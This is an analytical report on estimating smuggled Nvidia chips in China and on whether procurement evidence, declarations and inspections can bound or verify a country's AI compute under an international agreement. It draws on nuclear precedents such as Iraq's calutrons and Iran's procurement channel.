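Accuracy is the share of the alleged chips that smugglers really did send to China. Epoch AI put it at about 80 per cent, with a range of 61 to 94. The detection rate is the share of all diverted chips that investigators or journalists ever find out about. Epoch AI's middle value was 25 per cent, which gives

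282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

The next table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, with and without the Megaspeed allegation.

| Detection rate | All allegations, H100e | Without Megaspeed, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 282,000 | 171,000 |
| 60 per cent | 376,000 | 228,000 |
| 25 per cent | 902,000 | 547,000 |
| 10 per cent | 2.3 million | 1.4 million |

The estimate is eight times as large at the bottom of the detection range as at the top, but changes by only about half across the whole accuracy range. Better evidence about how many cases remain hidden would therefore help much more than better evidence about individual cases.

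The simple formula gives 900,000 at the middle values, but Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is 530,000. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI discounted individual cases before applying its general discount for accuracy. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints of these ranges reduces the alleged total to about 191,000 H100e, and the formula then gives about 612,000. The remaining gap probably comes from the shapes of the probability distributions over the ranges or from discounts on smaller cases.

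### How far the answer depends on Megaspeed

Without Megaspeed, the middle figure falls from 902,000 to 547,000. Analysts have good reason to consider both, because the evidence about the missing chips is disputed. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, reviews that evidence in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

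Megaspeed has announced an audit of its own inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The auditors may have to look for more than the 136,000 chips in the original customs count, which ended in November 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company kept importing chips after the point when Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed. At the average price in the earlier customs data, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, some of which may have arrived after the count ended.

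The Supermicro and Megaspeed entries might also include some of the same chips. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, as separate firms. But in the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors say the defendants diverted servers "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

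That connects the people, but it doesn't show that Epoch AI counted any chip twice. The Supermicro entry counts servers that Company-1 ordered, while the Megaspeed entry counts chips that entered Malaysia and Indonesia in Megaspeed's name and that Nvidia had not found. A server would be counted in both only if Company-1 ordered it, Megaspeed imported it and Nvidia had not found it.

The order of more than 1,000 servers allegedly placed for Megaspeed gives an idea of the possible size of the error. At eight B200s each, 1,000 servers would hold about 20,000 H100e. If both entries included them, the middle figure would fall by

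20,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 64,000 H100e,

to about 838,000. In the extreme case, where every missing Megaspeed chip was also a Supermicro chip, the answer would again be 547,000.

The Supermicro entry could also be too small. The Straits Times describes one scheme, involving the new defendant Shuwei Shao, to divert more than $2.5 billion in servers. But the newsletter article *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) attaches that sum to an earlier charge in the case. If the newsletter is right, Shao's servers may be additional to the $2.5 billion. Until somebody compares serial numbers, it makes sense to keep both entries and to give 547,000 alongside 900,000.

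### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its middle estimate of that rate partly on detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It thought fraud was a better comparison than drug smuggling, since one arrest can expose earlier deals.

The comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud has weaknesses. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion their ordinary checks miss, but nobody has done this for exported chips. A company that commits fraud has auditors and shareholders who may notice, while a shell company may have neither. But dealers can sell restricted chips openly in mainland China, so reporters can observe the trade, which they can seldom do with tax evasion.

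Epoch AI also gives two different ranges, 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 in a footnote. The conclusion also uses 80, so the footnote may be left over from an earlier version. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, which is 282,000 H100e at 80 per cent and 376,000 at 60 under the simple formula.

A single rate for every case is itself a simplification, since large schemes are probably easier to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators find 70 per cent of the chips in schemes as large as Supermicro's and Megaspeed's but only 10 per cent of the rest. Then

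252,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.7 + 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 528,000 H100e.

This is far below 900,000, even though the assumed rate for small cases is the lowest in Epoch AI's range. Nearly half of the total would then come from small schemes, which make up only a tenth of the known allegations.

Some of the known cases took more than a year to become public, so chips diverted in late 2025 had little chance of appearing in Epoch AI's study, published the following April. The detection rate at that time was therefore probably lower for 2025 than for 2024, and the 2025 rate should rise as more cases become public.

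For the same reason, analysts can't simply add each new case to the formula. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. The report is based on two people who know her. The alleged total is larger than in all twelve of Epoch AI's allegations combined, though some may be the same chips as Megaspeed's. If the report is true, part of the smuggling that Epoch AI counted as undetected has now been detected. An analyst who added the chips and still divided by 25 per cent would count that part twice.

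The resale estimate provides a rough check on the detection rate, because Epoch AI made the estimate without using that rate. The diversion median implies that about 132,000 H100e (530,000 × 0.25) are both known and real. Dividing that number by the resale median of 700,000 gives a detection rate of 19 per cent, not far from the guess. But the ends of the resale range give 58 and 6 per cent, so the check rules out very little.

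### Evidence that could replace the guess

Inspecting a random sample of chips would be the most direct way to measure diversion. Suppose officials chose 1,000 chips at random from a million sold in Southeast Asia and could not find 30 of them. The missing share would be 3 per cent, plus or minus about one percentage point, or roughly 20,000 to 40,000 of the million chips. That range is much narrower than an eightfold one. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the missing chips went to China, and decide how to treat owners who refused a visit.

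Serial numbers would allow another method, which biologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and note how many have marks. For chips, one list could come from diversion cases and the other from repair shops in China:

total = (chips on first list × chips on second list) ÷ chips on both.

If court papers listed 2,000 diverted chips, repairers had seen 500 smuggled ones, and 100 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10,000, of which court papers would have captured 20 per cent. The method assumes that repairers are no more likely to see a chip from a known case than any other. If both lists came mainly from the biggest dealers, too many chips would match and the estimate would be too low.

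The *Financial Times* reported sales of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips between April and July 2025, and often mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch AI had no serial numbers, so it could not tell how many of these servers were the same as those in the indictment. Knowing the overlap would help measure the detection rate.

The share of goods that officials stop in a known case does not show what share they stop overall. In the Taiwanese case, officials intercepted 56 of 130 servers, or 43 per cent. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that all 56 were among the 64 sent through Japan, where there were problems with their documents. The other 66 all got through, so the share stopped within this one scheme ranged from 88 per cent on the Japan route to zero elsewhere. Nobody can calculate such a share for schemes that officials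 have never noticed.

### What trade statistics suggest

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because a smuggler has reason to hide the destination when the goods leave Malaysia but less reason to hide the goods when they arrive in China.

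The $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip. It would represent closer to 50,000 if importers declared Chinese black-market prices, which can be twice as high. Neither figure depends on a detection rate or on dealers' claims.

The gap may have innocent explanations too. China usually records imports by country of origin, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong may count as Malaysian in Chinese data but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. Records of individual shipments could separate these explanations, but national totals can't. The comparison also misses anything that reached China by another route.

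### Estimates for 2026

The CNAS estimate stops at the end of 2024, and those from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI stop a year later. A newer figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that is

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW = 1.25 million H100s.

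The H100e figure would be higher if many of the chips were B200s or B300s, which do more work per watt, or if the 1.5 gigawatts covered only the chips' own power use. The smuggled amount would be lower if the total included H200s that entered under licence.

For comparison, if smuggling continued throughout 2026 at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, the total would reach about 1.14 million H100e by the end of the year. Epoch AI thought that looser export controls and the exposure of several large operations might reduce smuggling. But Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy, so buyers who wanted more still had a reason to turn to smugglers.

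## Whether procurement intelligence can bound a rival's total compute

A compute limit would cover everything a country has, however it obtained it. The number of smuggled chips is only one term in a longer sum:

total compute = lawful imports + diverted chips + domestic production + chips rented abroad − failed or retired chips.

Rented chips belong in the sum only if the agreement limits the computing power a party uses, as well as what it owns.

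### The balance for China

ChinaTalk has published the fullest attempt to estimate the terms of this sum for China. The figures in the table run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Term | H100e | 90 per cent range | Main source | What procurement evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts | Nearly all of them |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases, dealers, a simulation | Cases that somebody noticed |
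| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Chinese companies' reports | Imported parts and machines only |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders, press reports, a simulation | The data centre's purchases, seldom its tenants |
| Failed or retired | Not estimated | None | Repair firms | Some orders for spare parts |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

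Lawful imports are the easiest to measure because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but these chips are weak and add only 224,000 H100e. It also bought 116,000 H800s, each equal to one H100e. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the 2022 controls. The later models were made for China, so nearly all of their sales count as Chinese imports. Lawful sales in 2026 have added little so far, if Grunewald's low estimate of H200 deliveries is right.

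A single piece of news can sharply change the estimate for diverted chips. Aqib Zakaria, who compiled the balance, raised his estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

Nobody has a good figure for chips that have burnt out or been scrapped, and Zakaria left them out. The omission matters little so far, because the total would fall by only about 2 per cent even if Chinese owners had scrapped every A100 they bought lawfully. It would matter more under a compute limit, when an owner could report a working chip as dead and move it to a secret site, so an inspector should ask to see any chip reported dead.

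Some errors cancel out in the total, such as counting rented chips as diverted. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed count as diverted if they went to China, but belong in the rental term if Chinese companies rented them in Malaysia. The compute available to China is the same either way.

The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million matches the sum of the four low estimates and the sum of the four high ones. That range would be right if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The right range is probably between these two, since the smuggling and rental figures both depend on guesses about what reporters have missed.

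Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their work. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, without having seen Zakaria's number. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino described his method as the less precise of the two and acknowledged that both estimates could be off by the same amount by coincidence.

### Domestic chips and their foreign parts

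Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. One American company's sales records would then have given a nearly complete measure of the country's AI computing power. But by the end of 2025, about half the computing power physically in China came from Chinese companies' chips, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

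Huawei accounts for 78 per cent of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 much weaker chips. Eight smaller firms account for most of the rest. Zakaria took many of these numbers from company reports, and he expects more detail from firms that plan to go public. These companies currently want investors to know how much they sell, but under a compute limit some would have a reason to hide it.

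The counts are also less reliable than they look. Epoch AI cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascend 910s for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.25 million over about two years unless Huawei far exceeded its plans or the sources counted units differently. Converting Chinese chips to H100 equivalents adds more uncertainty, because outsiders have seldom tested whether the chips reach their advertised speeds.

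Some of these "domestic" chips contain silicon made in Taiwan. US rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. In October 2024 analysts took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, and the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Outside estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained through intermediaries range from about two million to nearly three million.

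A 910B uses one such die and a 910C uses two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's balance contain

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies.

TSMC's dies could therefore account for all of them, even though the Chinese foundry SMIC also makes Ascend dies. An analyst who added the TSMC dies to the balance separately would count the same chips twice. But if Huawei obtained 2.9 million TSMC dies, at least a million may be left over. Those would come to about 384,000 H100e if paired in 910Cs, but the balance omits them because nobody has turned them into finished chips.

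Orders placed through an intermediary look like any other customer's orders, so trade records would not have exposed them. TSMC's own files record how many wafers it made for each customer and could settle how many dies Huawei received. The American rule of November 2026 also covers orders placed through intermediaries. It presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list.

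A die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI calls the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. Each 910C carries eight stacks of it and is worth about 0.77 H100e, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e built from 910Cs would need

100,000 ÷ 0.77 × 8 ≈ 1 million stacks.

A million missing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be easier to notice than a secret building, provided the memory comes from one of the three big foreign makers. It is uncertain how much of their earlier stockpile Chinese firms still have. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by November, yet Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Old stock would run out and smuggled stacks would be missing from somebody's accounts, but a new Chinese production line could keep increasing its output.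 Until somebody identifies the supplier, analysts can't use memory to set a firm upper limit on Huawei's output.

### Chips rented abroad

Rental is the largest term in estimates of a rival's total compute and the hardest to measure. Customs records can show that a Malaysian data centre imported 10,000 chips, but not whether its customers are in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the world's AI chips but not who uses them. According to the dataset, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

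Zakaria started with known projects, including a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and sites that Tencent and Alibaba use across Southeast Asia. He then multiplied their total to allow for unreported arrangements. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, but none would tell him.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel long distances. This delay would be a problem for a job split between Johor and Beijing, but it should matter much less if the whole job runs in Johor and the company only sends instructions and collects the finished model.

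The November rule should improve the figures, because data centres now need a licence to serve Chinese companies above its threshold of about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to linked data centres combined, and the rule also covers operators that take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. A company that wanted 100,000 H100e without any licence would have to rent from more than 130 unconnected sites, each just under the threshold. It might manage a few such rentals, but 130 would require many contracts and payments.

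The rule leaves other routes open. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also write that operators with Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If smugglers get those chips, the rental figure will fall and the diversion figure will rise.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it was still not law in early December. The act would strengthen the government's authority over rented computing power, but would not by itself produce a count of it. To get that count, Zakaria wants the rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers.

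### How 100,000 H100e disappear

Epoch AI's figures allow a simpler calculation that leaves rental out. Epoch AI writes that the known smuggling allegations, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself. That puts lawful and domestic chips at about 1.2 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's range for diverted chips gives

low end: 1.2 million + 290,000 ≈ 1.5 million

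high end: 1.2 million + 1.6 million = 2.8 million.

Suppose China had agreed to own no more than 2 million H100e, actually had 1.95 million, and then secretly built a cluster of 100,000. The cluster would put China over the limit. It would also be a major installation, drawing about 120 megawatts at the power needs that Scher and Thiergart calculated. But the estimate's range is 13 times the size of the cluster, and both 1.95 and 2.05 million fall near the middle of it, so an analyst could not tell from the estimate whether China had exceeded the limit.

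A rule of thumb gives the size of violation that an estimate can reveal. Suppose an inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation and will accept a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest party. If the errors follow a bell curve, the violation must be at least 3.3 standard deviations. A 90 per cent range is also about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so

smallest violation reliably revealed ≈ width of the 90 per cent range.

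For Epoch AI's range that is about 1.3 million H100e. The rule is rough here because the smuggling estimate has a long upper tail.

This calculation treats the 1.2 million as exact, and it isn't. With ChinaTalk's ranges for lawful imports and domestic production in its place, the extremes become

low end: 395,000 + 560,000 + 290,000 ≈ 1.2 million

high end: 570,000 + 1.1 million + 1.6 million ≈ 3.3 million.

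If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90 per cent range is about 1.4 million wide. Domestic output then adds little to the uncertainty at present, because the smuggling estimate is much less precise. Rental adds more, widening the range to about 1.9 million.

Counting data centres can set a minimum for a rival's total compute, but not a maximum. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Finding another site raises the minimum but doesn't show how much compute remains hidden.

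### What nuclear inspectors have that chip analysts lack

IAEA inspectors also add and subtract, but they begin with a declared inventory. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material each plant holds, and for each accounting period

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors check the records and measure the closing stock themselves. They look for a loss as large as a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a first bomb might require. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

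Even this method has trouble at large plants that handle material in bulk. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and can measure it to within 1 per cent. One standard deviation is then 80 kilograms, and by the same 3.3 rule the smallest loss that annual accounting would reliably reveal is

3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg,

or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

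Accounting works much better for whole fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them. AI chips are more like the assemblies than the plutonium. If China declared 2 million chips by serial number and location, inspectors who could visit the sites might find a discrepancy of a few thousand.

No such declaration exists. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's balance puts the chips in China at 1.8 million H100e. If officials meant 8-bit arithmetic, their figure equals only half as many H100e. They may also have left out smuggled chips whose owners didn't report them. An inspector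 can't check a national total that comes without addresses or serial numbers.

A declaration would also leave open the harder question of whether hidden data centres exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates this question from the task of accounting for known data centres. Intelligence agencies could work on both without the other side's permission, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of such work as unclear. Procurement intelligence would matter most for finding hidden sites, because the rival would still have had to obtain the chips it did not declare.

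### The enrichment plant that buying patterns missed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and correctly confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium by a method that neither the inspectors nor foreign intelligence had detected on any significant scale.

The method was electromagnetic separation, which uses a machine called a calutron. It vaporises a uranium compound, gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned them because they need enormous amounts of electricity and labour. It later published much of the technology.

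Iraq took up calutron enrichment in the early 1980s. A calutron consists mainly of a large iron magnet, copper coils, a vacuum chamber, pumps and high-voltage power supplies. Few of these goods were on export control lists, and all had ordinary industrial uses. Iraq bought some abroad and made others at home. Western governments had noticed some of Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, which needed special steel and unusual machine tools. But analysts had little reason to connect an order for iron or copper with uranium enrichment, especially since they thought calutrons were obsolete.

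Iraq built its main plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a second at Ash Sharqat. Foreign governments did not recognise Tarmiya as an enrichment plant until after the war. In June 1991, inspectors acting on a defector's information photographed Iraqis driving the magnets away on trucks, while soldiers fired warning shots. Tarmiya had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium by then. Inspectors estimated that the completed plant could have produced about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

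The supplier states agreed on a list of dual-use goods the following year, partly in response to Iraq. By then it was clear that analysts had mistakenly watched for the goods needed by the method they would have chosen themselves. A watch list built around Nvidia chips and HBM has the same weakness. A government determined to evade a limit might use older processors, or chips designed around slower memory that nobody tracks.

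Such a route would have drawbacks. Calutrons were slow and wasted power, and a cluster of inferior chips would need more buildings and electricity for the same work, which would give satellites and informants more to find. But Iraq's neighbours could not have relied on those drawbacks to stop its calutron programme.

### How far a few factories can set a ceiling

The case for a useful upper bound begins with how few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Their records could give the number of chips made, and governments could subtract those they locate outside China:

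foreign chips that could be in China = chips made − chips located elsewhere.

Smugglers can't lower this figure by hiding their routes, because a chip they deliver to China is still missing from everywhere else. Scher and Thiergart favour a version of this approach in which inspectors register chips at an agreed starting point, such as the factory, and track them from then on. Nanos and colleagues already compare chip shipments with the data centres they can find outside China, and have consistently found more chips leaving the factories than those data centres contain.

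A surplus of this kind could mean smuggling, but it could also mean chips in warehouses or unlisted data centres. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the world total at 20 million H100e, so an error of 1 per cent is 200,000. An estimate could reliably reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000 only if its error were no more than about 30,000, or 0.15 per cent. Public estimates of chip sales are far less accurate than that. Chipmakers with complete serial-number records might achieve that accuracy if owners around the world also let someone check their chips.

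Huawei's small output and dependence on foreign memory are grounds for optimism about bounding domestic production, but a modest error in estimating that output would still amount to a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If Nvidia only kept up its pace from the last quarter of 2025, it would make 11.8 million H100e in a year. Four per cent of that is about 470,000, so an analyst who was wrong about Huawei by a quarter would be off by more than 100,000 H100e.

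Those who doubt that a ceiling is possible point to growing Chinese production. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Chinese chipmakers should take a much larger share of domestic AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* includes a forecast that would almost exactly reverse Nvidia's old position in that market.

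*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, shows how much could depend on this growth. In its scenario of strict American controls, the United States has 17 times as much installed computing power in 2030 as Chinese firms can use if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times as much if production grows quickly. For the same American total, China's compute would be more than three times as large in the second case, and an inspector with perfect records of Nvidia's sales could not tell which case had come true. Successful controls would also make the inspector's job harder, because they would shrink the part of China's supply that foreign companies can count.

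The two arguments apply to different periods. While Chinese chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), imported machine tools and a stock of TSMC dies, analysts can use procurement evidence to set an upper bound on how many China could have made, but not an exact count. Once Chinese firms make HBM in volume, an upper bound would require inspectors, or at least informants, inside Chinese factories. Imported lithography machines would still provide a clue, but the number of good chips a factory gets from each machine varies too much for a close estimate.

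The table applies the 3.3 rule to each kind of bound. The errors in the last three rows are illustrative.

| Bound | Information needed | Smallest violation reliably revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from documented chips | Invoices, seizures, serial numbers | One chip, if it is missing from a full declaration |
| Public estimate of chips in China | Court cases, dealers, company reports | About 1.4 million H100e |
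| The same, plus rented chips | Also cloud contracts and tenders | About 1.9 million H100e |
| World production minus located chips, 1 per cent error | Good factory and ownership records | About 660,000 H100e, foreign chips only |
| The same, 0.15 per cent error | Serial numbers and inspections worldwide | About 100,000 H100e, foreign chips only |
| One year of Huawei output from its memory supply, 10 per cent error | Known HBM stocks and all new supply | About 155,000 H100e |

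Investigators who can establish only a minimum for a rival's computing power can still show that a declaration is false if they happen to find a single undeclared chip. Without a declaration, they can show a violation only if the documented chips alone exceed the limit. On today's public evidence, China could add computing power equal to about three-quarters of what it already has at home before outsiders could be confident that anything had changed.

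## Using procurement intelligence to check a limit on compute

If rivals agreed to limit compute, analysts could check each side's declaration instead of having to estimate how much computing power it owns. Each party would list its chips and their locations, chipmakers would open their sales records to inspectors, and either side could demand an explanation of any discrepancy. Analysts would then need procurement evidence only to find false or missing entries.

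### From a declaration to a finding

Inspectors would begin by matching purchases with the declaration. Every serial number in a chipmaker's records should match either a chip at a declared data centre, in a warehouse or in transit, or a record of destruction. Inspectors can test this with a small sample, provided they draw it from the seller's records, because a sample from the buyer's declaration would include only chips the buyer chose to declare.

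Suppose a country bought 2 million chips and hid 100,000 of them, or 5 per cent. The chance that a random sample of 59 purchases includes at least one hidden chip is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 per cent.

But if honest owners lose track of 1 per cent of their chips, a sample of 59 would include a missing one 45 per cent of the time even when nobody was cheating. A missing chip is therefore only a reason to examine the order it came from.

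The order's paperwork names a delivery address, a freight forwarder and a payer, which help inspectors choose sites to visit. Inspectors can also check who bought transformers, cooling equipment and network switches for the same area. Hiding a site requires further purchases. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built underwater to avoid detection by satellite. The owner might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there could reveal the project.

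The next step is to challenge the other government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty under which a government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the challenger can take the matter to the treaty's executive council and ask for a challenge inspection. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation.

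Five days is long enough to truck a few hundred servers away, so the challenger should have the suspected site under observation before it asks. It can also ask about a batch of serial numbers without mentioning the site. That protects whoever identified the site, and a guilty government won't know which one to empty.

A government's answer is most useful when inspectors can check it with someone the government doesn't control. A letter from its own trade ministry adds little evidence, but if the government says the servers went to a company in Brazil, inspectors can visit the company and switch the machines on.

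Many answers will be neither convincing nor plainly false. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one place, a temporary shutdown of particular clusters, and partial penalties. These steps give a government options between staying silent and making a public accusation that may turn out to be wrong, as the one over the Yinhe did. The draft treaty leaves the formal decision to its executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so an accused country might help judge its own case.

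### What the proposals ask of procurement evidence

Scher and Thiergart's scheme relies mostly on the chip supply chain. They doubt that verification could depend mainly on searching for hidden data centres, because a capable state could split a training run among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. They think a government could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more than using one site. Inspecting every sizeable data centre would also mean entering many that run classified networks or have no AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for data centres might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

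Baker and colleagues divide verification into six methods, or layers, each meant to be able to verify an agreement alone. Two of them include tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, or a substitute for that tracking. National intelligence is a separate layer because states have built up their agencies over decades and the IAEA has often learned of violations from those agencies. Giving an international body powers to spy would create new risks for every member.

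They class information from data centre suppliers, like financial audits, only as a supplement. These supplementary methods either cover too little of the problem or are easy to evade even when inspectors use them well. For example, a company can forge its accounts, though this is riskier when its staff can report the forgery to inspectors.

The draft treaty also relies on sales records, and adds monitoring of the black market to account for chips that those records lose track of. Inspectors would watch smugglers, informal resellers and repair shops, mainly to make sure that a secret state project isn't buying from them. The proposal also rates how useful each method would be for international verification at different cluster sizes, measured in H100 equivalents.

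| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Black-market monitoring | Not rated useful | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| Informants and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |

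These ratings are untested judgements, and the top row looks too generous. The draft rates the same records as only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities when they look for clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Those authorities would have complete records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples, so it is hard to see why the inspectors would do better.

### Iran's procurement channel

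The closest precedent for using purchases to verify an agreement is the procurement channel in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. For ten years, any state whose companies wanted to sell Iran goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists generally had to get approval from the UN Security Council first. EEAS's *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, the part of the deal that set up the channel, also covers sales by a state's citizens and transport on its ships.

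*Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, explains the procedure. The exporting state described the goods and identified the seller, the buyer, the intended use and the place of use. An Iranian authority signed a certificate confirming the use. The working group, which was made up of the deal's parties, including Iran, then had 20 working days, extendable to 30, to make a recommendation. If the Security Council approved the sale, it issued a letter that carried a reference number and could travel with the goods.

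This meant that a customs officer who found a listed machine tool on its way to Iran no longer had to show that it was for centrifuges. Selling it without approval was a violation unless an exemption applied.

The lists limited this advantage. Only three of the 30 attempted purchases that the UN panel investigated in 2013–14 involved listed goods. The deal partly addressed this by also requiring approval for unlisted goods that the exporting state judged could contribute to a breach.

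Few sellers used the channel. Frazier (2023), in *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted 52 proposals from five states since the deal took effect in January 2016. The Security Council approved 37 and rejected 5, and the exporting states withdrew the other 10. Decisions took 50 days on average.

*Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016, later updated) describes the first 16 proposals. About two-thirds came from Germany, and the goods included machine tools, carbon fibre and frequency changers. Six proposals were for Iran's car industry, which Albright and Stricker say Iran had used before as a front for illegal purchases.

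They found several weaknesses:

- Each government agency usually had between one and five days to examine a proposal, and a sale went ahead if nobody blocked it in time.
- Only the supplying country could check how Iran used dual-use goods, and Albright and Stricker knew of no such check by mid-2017.
- Sales for the Fordow enrichment site, the Arak reactor and Iran's light-water reactors needed only a notification.
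- Russia proposed deleting the records of sales that governments had refused before the deal.

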